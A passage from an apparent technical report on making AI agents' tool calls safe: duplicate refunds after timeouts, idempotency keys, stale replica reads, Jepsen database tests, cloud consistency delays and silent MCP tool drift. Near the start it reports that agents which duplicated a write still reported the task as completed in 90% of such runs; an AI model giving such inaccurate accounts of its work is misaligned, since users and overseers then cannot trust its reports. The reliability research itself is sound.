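|---|---|---|
| Timeout, but the write had succeeded | 9% | 4% |
| Error 500, but the write had succeeded | 21% | 6% |
| Timeout, and the write was still running | 61% | 9% |
| Timeout halfway through a batch | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Better models help with only some of these faults. In the main experiment, the six strongest models duplicated a write in 0.5% of runs after a lost reply, because they usually checked before trying again. When the write was still running, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, and even the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 25%. When the network delivered a request twice, all six models had duplicate writes in 74% or 75% of runs. The call had returned success, so the models had no sign of a problem, and the result depended on whether the service accepted an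 idempotency key and the agent had sent one.

These percentages apply to runs in which Li caused the fault, so they don't show how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use. The instructions also asked for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, the duplication rate for writes that were still running rose from 58% to 71%.

When a client library automatically retried failed calls up to three times without informing the model, the share of runs with exactly-once results fell from 72% to 50%. Strong models lost their advantage because the duplicate happened before they saw anything. In 90% of the main experiment's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so users would seldom have found out.

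The remaining duplicates in the right-hand column came largely from how models used keys. When a request timed out while the write was still running, agents resent it with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries led to a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. In two cases the model made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both led to duplicates.

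RetryBench shows that the wording of a label can confuse a model about which key to use on a retry. Liu and colleagues told models that a call had timed out and that repeating it with the original key was safe. Some prompts also mentioned a second, invalid key. When the prompt called this key an "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the right key in 39 of 40 cases. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the right key in only 10, used the wrong key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. Two larger GPT-5.6 models were right every time. The second label was misleading, and the team turned the models' reasoning off. A scaffold can avoid the problem by managing the keys itself, and Li recommends that it replace any key the model supplies on a retry.

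### Which refund does a key stand for?

If the scaffold chooses the keys, it needs a way to distinguish a retry from a new request. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, part of its guidance on agents, recommends computing the key from the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the content of the request. The same request then always has the same key, even if the scaffold restarts between attempts.

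But two identical requests may both be legitimate. Suppose the customer with order 1041 reports a scratch on one lamp, and the agent refunds $10. Later in the same conversation, the customer finds a scratch on the other lamp, and the agent calls refund(1041, 10) again. The workflow, task and request are the same, so the key is too. The service returns the first refund's confirmation number and pays nothing, but the agent tells the customer that a second $10 is on its way.

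AWS has published the counterargument as well. In *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (2021), Malcolm Featonby, an AWS engineer, points out that a customer who sends two identical requests for a virtual server may want two servers. Amazon therefore prefers an identifier that the caller chooses for each intended operation. The shop's scaffold could create one for each complaint about each lamp:

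| Situation | Key computed from the request | Key for each intended refund |
|---|---|---|
| The library resends the identical request | One refund | One refund |
| The model retries and rewords the "reason" field | New key, two refunds | Same key, and the service rejects the changed request |
| The customer is owed two refunds of $10 | Same key, one refund | Two keys, two refunds |

The second row applies only if the service compares requests. The scaffold can avoid the rejection by saving the original request and resending it instead of the model's new wording.

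Adding the time to a computed key is a poor compromise. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent, the action, the content and a block of time. The wrapper's own retries can share a key, but if the model repeats the call just after a new block starts, the key changes and the service may pay twice. Two legitimate refunds with the same content still count as one if they fall within the same block.

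Keys for intended operations are the better choice for payments, but the scaffold must be able to identify which operation the model intends. A second call to refund(1041, 10) could be a retry of the refund for the first lamp or a new refund for the second. The scaffold can require the model to name the lamp, and if the request includes that name, a key computed from the request works too. But the model may name the wrong lamp, and a proof that covers any model output must include this case. The scaffold can still enforce the refund rule by holding all further refunds on an order until it has determined the outcome of the last one.

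### When the scaffold itself crashes

A key is useful only if the scaffold still has it when it retries, and a scaffold that crashes after requesting the refund could lose the key. Durable-execution systems save a program's progress step by step so that it can resume after a crash. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes two modes for its own system. By default, each step runs at least once, and a step interrupted by a crash runs again. In the other mode, the system saves a note that the step has started before running it. If it later finds the note but no result, it reports an interruption instead of repeating the step.

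The second mode limits each attempt rather than the whole job, so a separate retry rule can still run the step again. For a card payment, AWS recommends combining it with a no-retry rule. This guarantees that the step runs at most once, not "exactly once end-to-end" as AWS says. If the crash comes after the note but before the payment, the payment never happens.

If the payment service accepts idempotency keys, AWS recommends generating the key in a separate step so that the system saves it. Without a saved key, the program generates a different one when it resumes, and the service treats the retry as a new request. AWS also advises treating a duplicate-request error as a sign that the first attempt probably succeeded. This is risky with Stripe or monday.com, where error 409 can mean that the first attempt is still running and could still fail.

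A scaffold can prevent duplicates and still be unable to determine whether the refund happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this by interrupting an agent's scaffold at chosen points. The full version saved each action before sending it, used keys, and after a crash checked its own records against the target system's. It caused no repeated effects in 200 trials with a crash or a replayed request, while each of three simpler versions caused 117. When Xu switched off the check after a crash but kept the keys, there were still no duplicates. However, in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the scaffold could not determine whether the action had happened.

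The full version also had about one-seventh the throughput of the simplest one. It marked an action as finished only if a record had been saved, so when Xu made saves fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. A shop could reasonably accept these drawbacks for refunds, which are few and cost money when they go wrong, and use something faster for looking up orders.

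## Reads that are stale or out of order

A scaffold can check whether a refund went through by looking up the order, and the proof of the refund rule relies on such a lookup before every payment. The proof's second line states that get_order returns the current price and total. Many services break this assumption in normal operation, because a lookup can read a copy of the data that is older than the latest change.

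Services keep several copies of their data so that one can take over when another fails, and so that lookups can go to whichever copy is nearest or least busy. Commonly, one copy (the primary) accepts all changes and forwards them to the others (replicas), which answer read-only requests. Many services confirm a change, such as a refund, and let the replicas catch up afterwards, because waiting for every replica would let one slow machine hold up every customer. Developers may get replicas without thinking about it, since some cloud companies include one or two in their default production setup, as Alvaro and Kingsbury (2023) note in *MySQL 8.0.34*, a test report on that database.

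### Four promises about reads

A consistency model is the set of histories that a service may produce, where a history records who requested what, when, and with what result. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that the database treats as a unit, and it commits when its changes take effect for others. The definitions here follow *A distributed systems reliability glossary*, which Antithesis wrote with Jepsen, a consultancy that tests databases.

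In these examples, refunds on order 1041 total $15 until the scaffold's $20 refund raises the total to $35. In the snapshot isolation example, the shop pays the refund as store credit, so one transaction raises both the refund total and the customer's credit.

| Model | What it requires | Allowed | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual consistency | Once changes stop, all copies reach the same value at some later time | The scaffold reads $35, then $15, then $35 | The copies disagree forever |
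| Read-your-writes | A process that makes a change finds it in all its later reads | The scaffold reads $35 while an employee reads $15 | The scaffold reads $15 |
| Snapshot isolation | Each transaction reads from one snapshot of the whole database, and commits only if nobody else has since changed the records it writes | A transaction reads the old total and the old credit | A transaction reads the new total and the old credit |
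| Linearizability | Operations on a record appear to happen one at a time, in an order that agrees with real time | A read that overlaps the refund returns $15 or $35 | Anyone reads $15 after the refund call has returned |

The models run roughly from weak to strong, but some can't be ranked against each other. Linearizability implies read-your-writes, as Jepsen explains, but covers only one record at a time. Snapshot isolation covers the whole database, but the snapshot may be old, so a scaffold could refund $20 and then read the total from before the refund.

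Snapshot isolation can also allow excess refunds, depending on how the shop records them. If the shop keeps a running total in one record, two simultaneous refunds both try to update it and only one commits. But if the shop adds a ledger line for each refund and sums the lines, the two transactions write different records, so both commit. Each transaction reads a total of $15 and adds a $20 refund, which brings the total to $55. Alvaro and Kingsbury describe the same mistake with two electricians who each find a load of 70 amps on a 100-amp panel and add a 20-amp circuit.

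Stronger consistency models reduce availability. Snapshot isolation and linearizability work only while a majority of the machines can communicate. Read-your-writes requires less, but according to Jepsen's *Read Your Writes*, it survives a network failure only if clients never change which server they use. An agent's calls may not meet that condition. The shop's software might open a new connection for each tool call and send refunds to the primary but lookups to a replica. Each call would then count as a separate process, so read-your-writes would not guarantee that a lookup shows refunds the scaffold has already issued.

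### How an old read breaks the refund rule

Suppose the shop pays the $20 refund but the reply gets lost. The scaffold checks the order before trying again, which is normally good practice:

| Time | What happens | Real total | Total on the replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The shop pays $20 and the reply gets lost | $35 | $15 |
| 10:00:05 | The scaffold calls get_order, and a replica answers | $35 | $15 |
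| 10:00:06 | The scaffold finds $25 left and requests $20 again | $55 | $15 |
| 10:00:10 | The replica catches up | $55 | $55 |

An idempotency key would prevent this duplicate, but it wouldn't keep refunds within the limit. If the customer reports the second lamp a few seconds after the first, that refund is a new operation with its own key, and the scaffold again reads $25 left.

Reading back can also make a success look like a failure. Suppose a monitor calls get_order after each refund to check that the refunded total has risen. If a stale replica returns the old total of $15, the monitor reports a failed refund even though the customer has the money. The model or an employee may then issue the refund again. *Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees* (Bailis, 2014) gives the example of someone who can't find a tweet they have just posted and posts it again.

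With a lagging replica, get_order's contract can guarantee only that t_seen is a total the order had at some earlier time. Refunds only add to the total, so t_seen ≤ t. The scaffold may therefore overestimate the room left, but never underestimates it, so any error could lead it to allow a refund it should block.

For some other rules, old data is harmless. If the shop pays only after the warehouse has recorded the lamp's return, a lagging replica can delay a refund but can't cause a wrong one, because a recorded return stays recorded. The airline's rule is more like the refund rule, since "not flown" can stop being true at any moment. Developers can identify which facts in a proof can stop being true, since only those need a fresh read.

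### Jepsen's test of Amazon RDS

Even a service that documents a strong consistency model may not provide it. In the Jepsen report *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL 17.4*, Kingsbury (2025) tested Amazon's managed version of the PostgreSQL database. The clusters had a primary and replicas in separate data-centre zones, with one address for reading and writing and another for reading only. Snapshot isolation is the strongest consistency model PostgreSQL supports at both addresses.

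For each round, Kingsbury created a new cluster through Amazon's ordinary API and ran transactions against it from one machine. Each transaction read lists of integers or appended to them, and no integer was appended to the same list twice. A read of [4, 9] therefore shows that 4 was appended before 9 and that no later append was visible yet. A program called Elle uses these reads to infer which transactions must have come before others, and searches for cycles in that order.

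Kingsbury saw anomalies every few minutes in healthy clusters under moderate load, without injecting faults or triggering a switch to a backup machine. One two-minute run handled about 150 write transactions and 1,600 read-only transactions per second. The anomalies appeared in every version tested, from 13.15 to 17.4, the oldest and newest that Amazon then supported.

The two-minute run included these four transactions:

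| Transaction | What it did |
|---|---|
| T1 | Appended 9 to row 89 |
| T2 | Read row 89 as [4, 9] and row 90 as empty |
| T3 | Appended 11 to row 90 |
| T4 | Read row 89 as [4], appended 3 to row 90, and then read row 90 as [11, 3] |

Under snapshot isolation, each transaction has a start time s, when the database takes its snapshot, and a later commit time c, when its changes become visible to others. The reads imply four facts:

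1. T2 read the 9 that T1 appended, so T1 committed before T2 started: c₁ < s₂.
2. T2 did not find T3's 11, so T2 started before T3 committed: s₂ < c₃.
3. T4 found the 11 and appended after it, so T3 committed before T4 started: c₃ < s₄.
4. T4 did not find the 9, so T4 started before T1 committed: s₄ < c₁.

Together these give c₁ < s₂ < c₃ < s₄ < c₁. T1 would have to commit before it committed, which is impossible, so the cluster violated snapshot isolation. Kingsbury suggests that the cluster may provide parallel snapshot isolation, a slightly weaker model.

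This anomaly, a "long fork", differs from ordinary lag. If T2 had only read an old snapshot, there would be no contradiction, so the duplicate refund in the previous example could happen on a database that passed this test.

A long fork causes trouble when a rule depends on which of two independent events came first. Suppose the shop promises a voucher to the first customer who claims it, and Ana and Ben claim at almost the same moment. One scaffold reads from the primary, finds only Ana's claim and sends her the voucher. Another reads from a replica, finds only Ben's claim and sends him one too. Snapshot isolation doesn't allow both reads, because the first implies that Ana's claim committed earlier and the second implies that Ben's did. A developer could correctly prove from PostgreSQL's documented isolation level that the shop would never send both vouchers, but it still could.

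### AWS's reply

AWS responded with *Understanding transaction visibility in PostgreSQL clusters with read replicas*, which traces the anomaly to transactions becoming visible in different orders on the primary and its replicas. The primary writes each commit to a log, and replicas apply changes in the order of the log. On the primary, a transaction's changes stay invisible until PostgreSQL also removes it from a list of pending transactions. Two transactions that commit at nearly the same time can enter the log in one order and leave the list in the other.

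According to AWS, the same thing happens in self-managed clusters running the community version of PostgreSQL, whose developers have discussed it since at least 2013. AWS had also recently found it in its own tests. AWS says that no data is lost or corrupted, and that the problem "rarely impacts application correctness in practice" because most applications either work on related data, which forces transactions into a definite order, or impose their own order.

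| Question | Kingsbury | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Does the anomaly violate snapshot isolation? | Yes | Yes |
| How does RDS compare with ordinary PostgreSQL? | Weaker than a single server | The same as other clusters with replicas |
| How much does it matter? | Users should examine their transactions or test them | It rarely affects applications |
| What can users do? | Use only the main address, or include a write in every safety-critical transaction | Use shared counters, timestamps or database constraints where order matters |

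The two comparisons are compatible. Kingsbury had never observed the anomaly in standard PostgreSQL, but the report's comparison is with a single server, where AWS agrees it does not occur. Later evidence supports AWS's account of the anomaly's origin. In August, Borodin (2026) posted a test to the PostgreSQL developers' mailing list that reliably reproduces a long fork in the current development version, without any Amazon software.

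The disagreement is about how much these anomalies matter, which neither side measured. At Kingsbury's load, an anomaly every few minutes is about one per several hundred thousand transactions, and most anomalies would do no harm. AWS is probably right about the typical website. But a proof assumes that they never happen, and an agent that handles thousands of requests an hour has many chances to encounter one.

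PostgreSQL's developers had not shipped a fix by September 2026. They prefer to make changes visible in log order, but *Commit Sequence Numbers and Visibility* (Davis, 2026) explains why this is hard. Suppose transaction T1 must be safely on disk before anyone may read its changes, while transaction T2 doesn't wait for the disk. T1 enters the log first, but T2 finishes first. Under log order, a reader who gets T2's changes must also get T1's, although a crash could still erase them. Either the reader waits, T2 waits, or the reader receives data that may disappear. On 1 September, Davis was still working on a prototype and had nothing ready to post.

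### Other claims that failed a test

MariaDB Galera Cluster, another database, lets clients read and write on every machine. Kingsbury (2026), in *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, compared its documentation with test results:

| Documented claim | Test result |
|---|---|
| "No replica lag" | Stale reads every few minutes in healthy clusters |
| Isolation "between Serializable and Repeatable Read" | Lost updates in healthy clusters |
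| "No lost transactions" | Committed transactions lost when all machines crashed at about the same time, and occasionally after other crashes and network failures |

In a lost update, one transaction reads a value, another changes it, and the first then overwrites the change using the old value. Suppose two $10 refunds both read a total of $15 and both write $25. The shop has now refunded $35, but its ledger contains $25 on every machine. This is worse for the shop than lag because a stale replica eventually catches up, whereas even a fresh lookup of this ledger will keep returning the wrong total.

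Most losses from the simultaneous crashes occurred under a setting that MariaDB's documentation recommended as safer, and a stricter setting made them much rarer. In November 2026, MariaDB still listed Kingsbury's bug report on the stale reads as critical and unresolved.

A default setting also seems to have caused problems in Amazon's managed MySQL. Alvaro and Kingsbury found that its clusters returned combinations of results that no order of transactions could explain, even at the strictest isolation level. They suspect a setting that makes replicas commit transactions in the original order. MySQL had enabled it by default since version 8.0.27, but Amazon's defaults left it off. A developer who copied MySQL's manual into a contract would have described defaults that differed from those of the database the agent was using.

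Software that runs agents' workflows can have similar faults. Jepsen tested Orkes Conductor, a workflow platform whose maker also markets it for AI agents, and Orkes discussed the results in October 2026. Jepsen found three serious errors in which the platform could acknowledge a workflow and then abandon it, forget it, or mark it as completed without ever running it. A scaffold that read "completed" therefore could not safely treat it as proof that, for example, a customer had been paid. Version 5.5.6 fixed all three errors.

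### Delays in cloud control services

Some providers document that changes take time to appear. AWS's permission service, IAM, is eventually consistent, and *Troubleshoot IAM* attributes the delays to data travelling between servers and regions and to unexpired caches. AWS advises developers to keep permission changes out of critical code and to verify that a change has spread before production work depends on it.

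The delay matters most when someone wants to stop an agent. If the shop removes the agent's permission to issue refunds, some servers may accept its requests for a while longer. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives the service's typical delays as about two minutes for a policy change and several minutes, possibly hours, for a change in group membership. Removing someone from a group generally takes longer to spread than adding them. A shop that needs to stop an agent immediately should therefore put a switch in the scaffold to block the next call, and treat the permission change as a backup.

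Amazon EC2, which rents out virtual machines, has the same kind of delay. A program that creates a machine and immediately uses its new ID may get a "not found" error, although the machine exists. The same error is more dangerous after a request to terminate a machine. AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* states that the error does not mean the machine has stopped or will stop. An agent told to clean up after a test could report success while the machine kept running and adding to the bill.

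AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* describes similar errors in its encryption key service, where changes usually spread within a few seconds but can take several minutes. All this behaviour is documented, so a tool that behaves this way does not diverge from a contract that includes it. However, a contract that defines "not found" as "does not exist" is false.

### Amazon S3's move to strong consistency

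Consistency can also improve, as it did for Amazon S3, a service that stores files for other companies' programs. S3 was eventually consistent for its first fourteen years. InfoQ's *Amazon S3 Now Delivers Strong Read-After-Write Consistency* (2020) explains that S3 could store a file safely and still, for a short time, fail to return it to some requests. On 1 December 2020, AWS's *Amazon S3 now delivers strong read-after-write consistency automatically for all applications* (2020) announced that this delay was gone, at no extra charge. AWS's *Amazon S3 Strong Consistency* promises that any read after a successful write, overwrite or deletion gets the latest version, and that listings of files are up to date too. According to Barr, an AWS evangelist, customers no longer needed the add-on programs that had worked around stale reads.

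When S3 strengthened its consistency model, proofs about programs that used it remained valid, and developers didn't have to do anything. This is because a stronger model allows only some of the histories that a weaker one allows. Moving to a weaker model would allow histories that existing proofs don't cover. For the same reason, when documentation is unclear about freshness, it is safer to write the weaker guarantee into a contract.

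### What polling restores

A scaffold can handle delay by repeating the read until the expected change appears. AWS recommends this for EC2, with waits between reads that grow from a couple of seconds to a few minutes. Its command-line tool has a built-in version, described in *instance-exists*, that checks every five seconds and gives up after 40 failed checks, which takes a little over three minutes.

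Polling gives the scaffold something close to read-your-writes consistency for one particular change, but it can only confirm that the change happened, not rule it out. If the refund is still missing from the records after 40 checks, it may still be on its way to the replica, or the original request may still be running.

Even after a lookup returns an accurate answer, the next request may go to a different copy that has not caught up. This is presumably why AWS suggests adding a wait between EC2 commands even when the lookup was accurate.

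### What version numbers restore

Version numbers let a scaffold detect an old answer. Suppose the shop increases an order's version number by one at every change and includes the number in every reply. If the refund call returns version 7 and get_order then returns version 6, that reply predates the refund, so the scaffold can discard it and call get_order again. By storing the highest version it has received for each order and discarding any lower one, the scaffold gets read-your-writes for its confirmed refunds and never goes back to an older state, whichever copy answers.

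This doesn't help with changes the scaffold has no record of. If an employee has since created version 8, a read that returns version 7 still looks current. If the reply to the refund request was lost, the scaffold has no record of version 7, so it accepts version 6 and can issue the refund again.

### What conditional writes restore

Even a linearizable lookup can be out of date by the time the refund request arrives, because someone may change the order in between. A conditional write solves this by having the primary make the final check. The scaffold sends the version of the order on which it based its decision, and the shop records the refund only if the order still has that version. Similarly, a database using snapshot isolation does not commit a transaction whose records someone else has changed.

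Suppose an employee and the scaffold both want to refund $20 on order 1041:

| Step | Order on the primary afterwards |
|---|---|
| Both read version 6, with $15 refunded | Version 6, $15 refunded |
| The employee refunds $20 on condition that the version is 6 | Version 7, $35 refunded |
| The scaffold requests $20 on the same condition, and the shop refuses | Version 7, $35 refunded |
| The scaffold reads version 7, finds $5 left and declines the request | Version 7, $35 refunded |

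If a lagging replica returns version 6 again in the last step, the scaffold repeats its request and gets another refusal, which causes a delay but doesn't cost the shop any money.

The proof of the refund rule no longer requires get_order to return the current price and total, only the price and total that belonged to the version it reports, however old. If the refund succeeds, the order still had that version when it went through, so p = p_seen and t = t_seen. The rest of the argument works as before, and the proof now also covers the employee, whom the original proof had to exclude.

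For this to work, every change to the price or the total must increase the version, including the removal of a lamp from the order. A rule that spans several orders, such as a monthly limit per customer, needs a version number that covers all of them. The payment company doesn't know the shop's version numbers, so the shop has to record the refund before sending the money. If the payment then fails, the recorded refund total is too high, which can delay a legitimate refund but can't break the rule.

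Conditional writes don't replace idempotency keys. Suppose the shop records and pays a $10 refund but the reply gets lost. The scaffold repeats the request with the old version, and the shop refuses it. The scaffold then looks up the order, finds $15 left to refund and may request the same $10 again with the new version. The total refunded would stay within the order's price, but the customer would receive the refund twice.

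As with a new idempotency key, the shop's server has to check the version and record the refund in one step, or two simultaneous requests could both pass the check. The database won't necessarily prevent this. In one of Alvaro and Kingsbury's tests at MySQL's default isolation level, 446 of 9,048 successful transactions were involved in lost updates. Alvaro and Kingsbury advise programmers to lock a record explicitly when reading it, but a scaffold's developers usually can't tell whether the shop's programmers locked the record.

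## Behaviour that changes without notice

A contract that was accurate when a developer wrote it can become false later. Suppose the shop's owner proved the refund rule in January, when both tools matched their contracts exactly. The scaffold and the proof have stayed the same since then, but the tools may not have:

| What changed | Example at the shop | Would a schema comparison detect it? |
|---|---|---|
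| The service, under the same version name | Each refund now also removes the lamp from the order | No |
| A default | The "period" option of get_order now defaults to the last 90 days instead of all time | Only if the schema states the default |
| A dependency | The shop moves to a payment company that ignores idempotency keys | No |
| A limit | A search for past refunds returns 20 per page instead of 100 | Only if the schema states the limit |
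| A hosted model | A tool that judges photos of broken lamps gets a new model, which accepts photos the old one rejected | No |

### What a schema comparison detects

A scaffold can save each tool's definition and compare it with the current one. This catches interface changes, such as a removed tool or an optional parameter that has become required. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) lists both. Interface changes are often less dangerous than other kinds, because a call in the old form tends to fail before it transfers any money.

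A tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same. If a shop's refund tool switches the amount from cents to dollars, the schema still requires a number, so comparing the current definition with a saved copy won't reveal the change. The comparison also produces false alarms, since correcting a typo in a description changes the text but not how the tool behaves.

### Hyrum's law

Many providers announce breaking changes in advance, but they may disagree with their customers about which changes count as breaking. Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, is the observation that once an API has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its behaviours, whether or not anyone promised it.

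Suppose get_order lists refunds with a running total, oldest first, and the scaffold reads the total from the last line. Order 1041 has two refunds, so the running totals are $15 and $35. The shop's developers then decide to list the newest refund first. The reference page doesn't specify a sort order, so they consider the change compatible and don't announce it. The scaffold now reads $15 from the last line and approves another $20, which brings refunds to $55 on a $40 order.

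In this example, the new version of get_order still refines the shop's published specification, but it doesn't refine the stronger contract used in the proof. That contract also assumes an order for the lines, which the scaffold's developer inferred from a few trial calls. The provider checks the new version only against the published specification, so it doesn't check what the proof needs. Developers could avoid the problem by assuming only what the specification guarantees, but that is often too weak to prove the rule.

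### What each kind of pinning fixes

Pinning means asking for one fixed version of something instead of the latest. Some pins use a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data, which in practice changes whenever the data does.

| Pin | What it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Version number of a package | The package's own code, if the publisher can't overwrite a release | Dependencies, and any remote service the code calls |
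| Dated API version | The formats and behaviour that the provider has tied to that date | Limits, bug fixes and whatever else the provider considers compatible |
| Hash of a tool description | The text and schema that went into the hash | All the code behind the tool |
| Hash of a local package | The exact files on the machine | Dependencies outside the hash, settings, and any remote service |

Installing a tool server at an exact version does not guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the replies of 59 tools on 16 MCP servers, each installed at an exact version. When four of the servers were reinstalled at the same versions, three tools began returning different error messages. The servers' development kit accepted a wide range of releases of a validation library, and the paper attributes the new wording to the release that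 the reinstall selected. The change would not affect most agents, but it would affect a scaffold that recognised a refused call by the exact wording of the error. A lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency, can prevent this if the installer uses it.

Dated versions work differently because the provider runs the software. Stripe lets callers choose an API version by date and keeps the old formats working for them while it updates the system behind those formats. MCP also identifies its specifications by date, and every request now includes one, such as 2026-07-28. The date sets the format of the messages but doesn't control what the refund tool does.

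The hash of a remote tool's description is the weakest of these pins. The scaffold saves a hash of the description and schema that the server sends, so if the server's code changes but the description and schema don't, the hash still matches, whatever the new code does. The server could also send a hash of its code, but an ordinary client can't check that this is the code that ran. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38* that MCP has no mandatory check on a server's identity or content, so trust depends on the server's web address or local path.

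Chen and colleagues also tested how such a swap affects an agent. They replaced the code behind four calculation and unit-conversion servers without changing a byte of any tool's name or description. Of the 1,476 calls they could check, 93 returned a wrong value, and 15 of the 16 tasks received at least one. The benchmark still scored every task as a success. Hashing the tool descriptions could not have detected the swap. The agent used an older, mid-sized model, and a stronger one might have flagged some of the wrong values.

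Hashing a local package gives the strongest guarantee, especially if the hash also covers its dependencies. But a hash of the shop's connecting code would not change when the payment company updated its software.

### How an MCP client learns that a tool has changed

The desktop applications that Li and Gao studied refreshed their tool definitions when the user restarted the application, re-enabled a server or edited its configuration, though some did not support all three methods. An agent may run for weeks without any of these happening.

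The July 2026 specification provides two other ways to learn of changes. It is still the current version, since the Model Context Protocol Blog's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target release date for the next one.

The first is a notification, which a client requests by opening a long-lived connection and asking for notices about the tool list. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, a server must not send notices that the client hasn't requested, and it may decline to support those the client has requested. A server that has declared support "should" send a notice when its list changes, which in a specification is a strong recommendation rather than a requirement. According to Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, the official TypeScript kit sends the notice automatically when a developer registers, updates or disables a tool.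 The client still has to act on the notice. In *MCP*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reports that Cursor's command-line version ignored these notices until the next session.

The second is an expiry time. The Model Context Protocol requires every tool list to include a lifetime in milliseconds, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind this rule, describes the lifetime as an estimate, not a guarantee, and lets servers change the list before it expires. If the lifetime is five minutes and the shop changes a definition after one minute, a client without notifications may use the old definition for another four minutes. A client may also keep using an expired list when it can't fetch a new one.

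Both methods cover only the list. If the shop changes the code behind refund but leaves the definition alone, neither requires it to notify anyone. The protocol's maintainers have committed to waiting at least twelve months after deprecating one of the protocol's own features before removing it, but this policy doesn't cover the tools that servers offer.

### How often tools change

Most measurements cover what servers advertise, because researchers can collect it without calling any tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address between versions, and 40.6% had made at least one "silent" change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed. The latter group includes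 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects most of these moves to be routine, but the registry cannot distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

The 40.6% probably includes many edits that had nothing to do with how the tools work. Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, and 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs, but the registry limits descriptions to 100 characters. The count would also miss a new schema or a change in behaviour, because the registry holds no tool definitions.

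*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports that, over 89 days, the most active 5% of servers made 61% of all changes and three-quarters made none. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. If the changes had been spread randomly across servers, 35.8% of entries would have changed within 30 days, but only 11.9% did because the same servers kept changing.

The study by Chen and colleagues is much smaller but measures behaviour. They sent the same requests again eleven times over eleven weeks and compared the replies with the originals, allowing for each tool's normal variation. Seven of the 59 tools (12%) had changed, although every server's version number was the same:

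- Three were weather tools with new weather to report. A contract such as "returns current conditions" would still be true.
- Three were the tools whose error messages changed after the reinstall.
- One recommends pages from AWS's documentation. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, its replies differed from the originals by 0.10 after a day and by 1.00 after 55 days. Two other tools on the same server didn't change. The team attributes the drift to the documentation service behind the tool but did not identify a cause.

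The 12% is therefore not a rate of broken contracts. The true rate could be lower, because a different reply often satisfies the same contract, or higher, because 18 of the tools returned only errors, which would hide most changes. The team called only read-only tools, so the study gives no estimate for tools that move money.

### How quickly a set of contracts goes out of date

Even rare changes add up when an agent has many tools. As an illustration, suppose an agent uses 20 tools, and each changes in a way that breaks its contract once in two years (730 days) on average. Changes are independent and equally likely on any day. The chance that one tool's contract still holds after 90 days is

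e^(−90/730) ≈ 0.884

and the chance that all 20 still hold is

0.884²⁰ = e^(−20 × 90/730) ≈ 0.085

So there is only about an 8% chance that a proof using all 20 contracts still has true premises after three months.

The same formula shows how often to recheck the contracts. Together, the 20 tools produce one breaking change every 730/20 = 36.5 days. If the developer wants all the contracts to survive until the next check with probability q, the interval between checks can be at most

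T = −36.5 × ln q

| Chance that every contract survives until the next check | Longest interval |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25 days |
| 90% | 3.8 days |
| 95% | 1.9 days |
| 99% | 9 hours |

Rechecking limits how long a false contract goes unnoticed, but it can't undo what the agent did in the meantime. These tools have ten breaking changes a year. With weekly checks, each goes unnoticed for an average of three and a half days, so the proof has a false premise for roughly 35 days a year. Daily checks reduce that to about five days a year. Both figures assume that a check detects every relevant change, which is optimistic for tests run from outside.

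The 8% also depends on the tools being alike and independent. Other assumptions give different results, even with the same average of one change per tool every two years:

| Assumption | Chance that all 20 contracts hold after 90 days |
|---|---|
| All tools are alike and change independently | 8% |
| Each tool has a 75% chance of being one that never changes, and the others change every six months on average | 13% |
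| Four companies supply five tools each, and each company changes all five at once | 61% |

The second row resembles the pattern Bharti found in the registry. The third row is also plausible, since three of the seven changes in Chen and colleagues' study were on one weather server and three came from one reinstall. Shared changes are rarer, but each breaks several contracts at once.

The number of tools is the easiest thing for a developer to control. The refund rule depends on two contracts, one for get_order and one for refund. At the same rate of change, there would be a 78% chance that both still hold after 90 days, and checking them every 18 days would meet the 95% target. A developer with 20 tools and several rules can check the tools that each important rule depends on more often than the rest.

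Past changes are a poor guide to which tools to check first. Bharti ranked servers by how often their entries had changed and looked at the top 5%. This group contained only 26% to 29% of the already listed servers whose entries changed in the following weeks, and about 20% of those that rewrote their descriptions. Nearly half of the servers that changed were new arrivals with no history to rank. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and checking the whole registry on a fixed schedule. For the behaviour of a remote tool, only scheduled checks work, because the client has no hash that would change.

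## How service owners check an implementation against a specification

A service's owner can test it far more thoroughly than a customer can, because the owner has the source code, can start the program from any stored state and can crash it on purpose. The strongest check is a proof of the refinement condition, but proofs take a lot of work. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes an AWS program that decides whether to permit a request. Engineers specified, proved, compiled and tested it over four years. It went into production in early 2024 and runs three times faster than the program it replaced.

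Few teams can spend four years on one component. Lightweight formal methods take less work. They are partial, automated checks of a program against a precise specification that ordinary engineers can maintain. They find many bugs that normal tests miss, but passing them doesn't prove that the program is correct.

### ShardStore and its reference models

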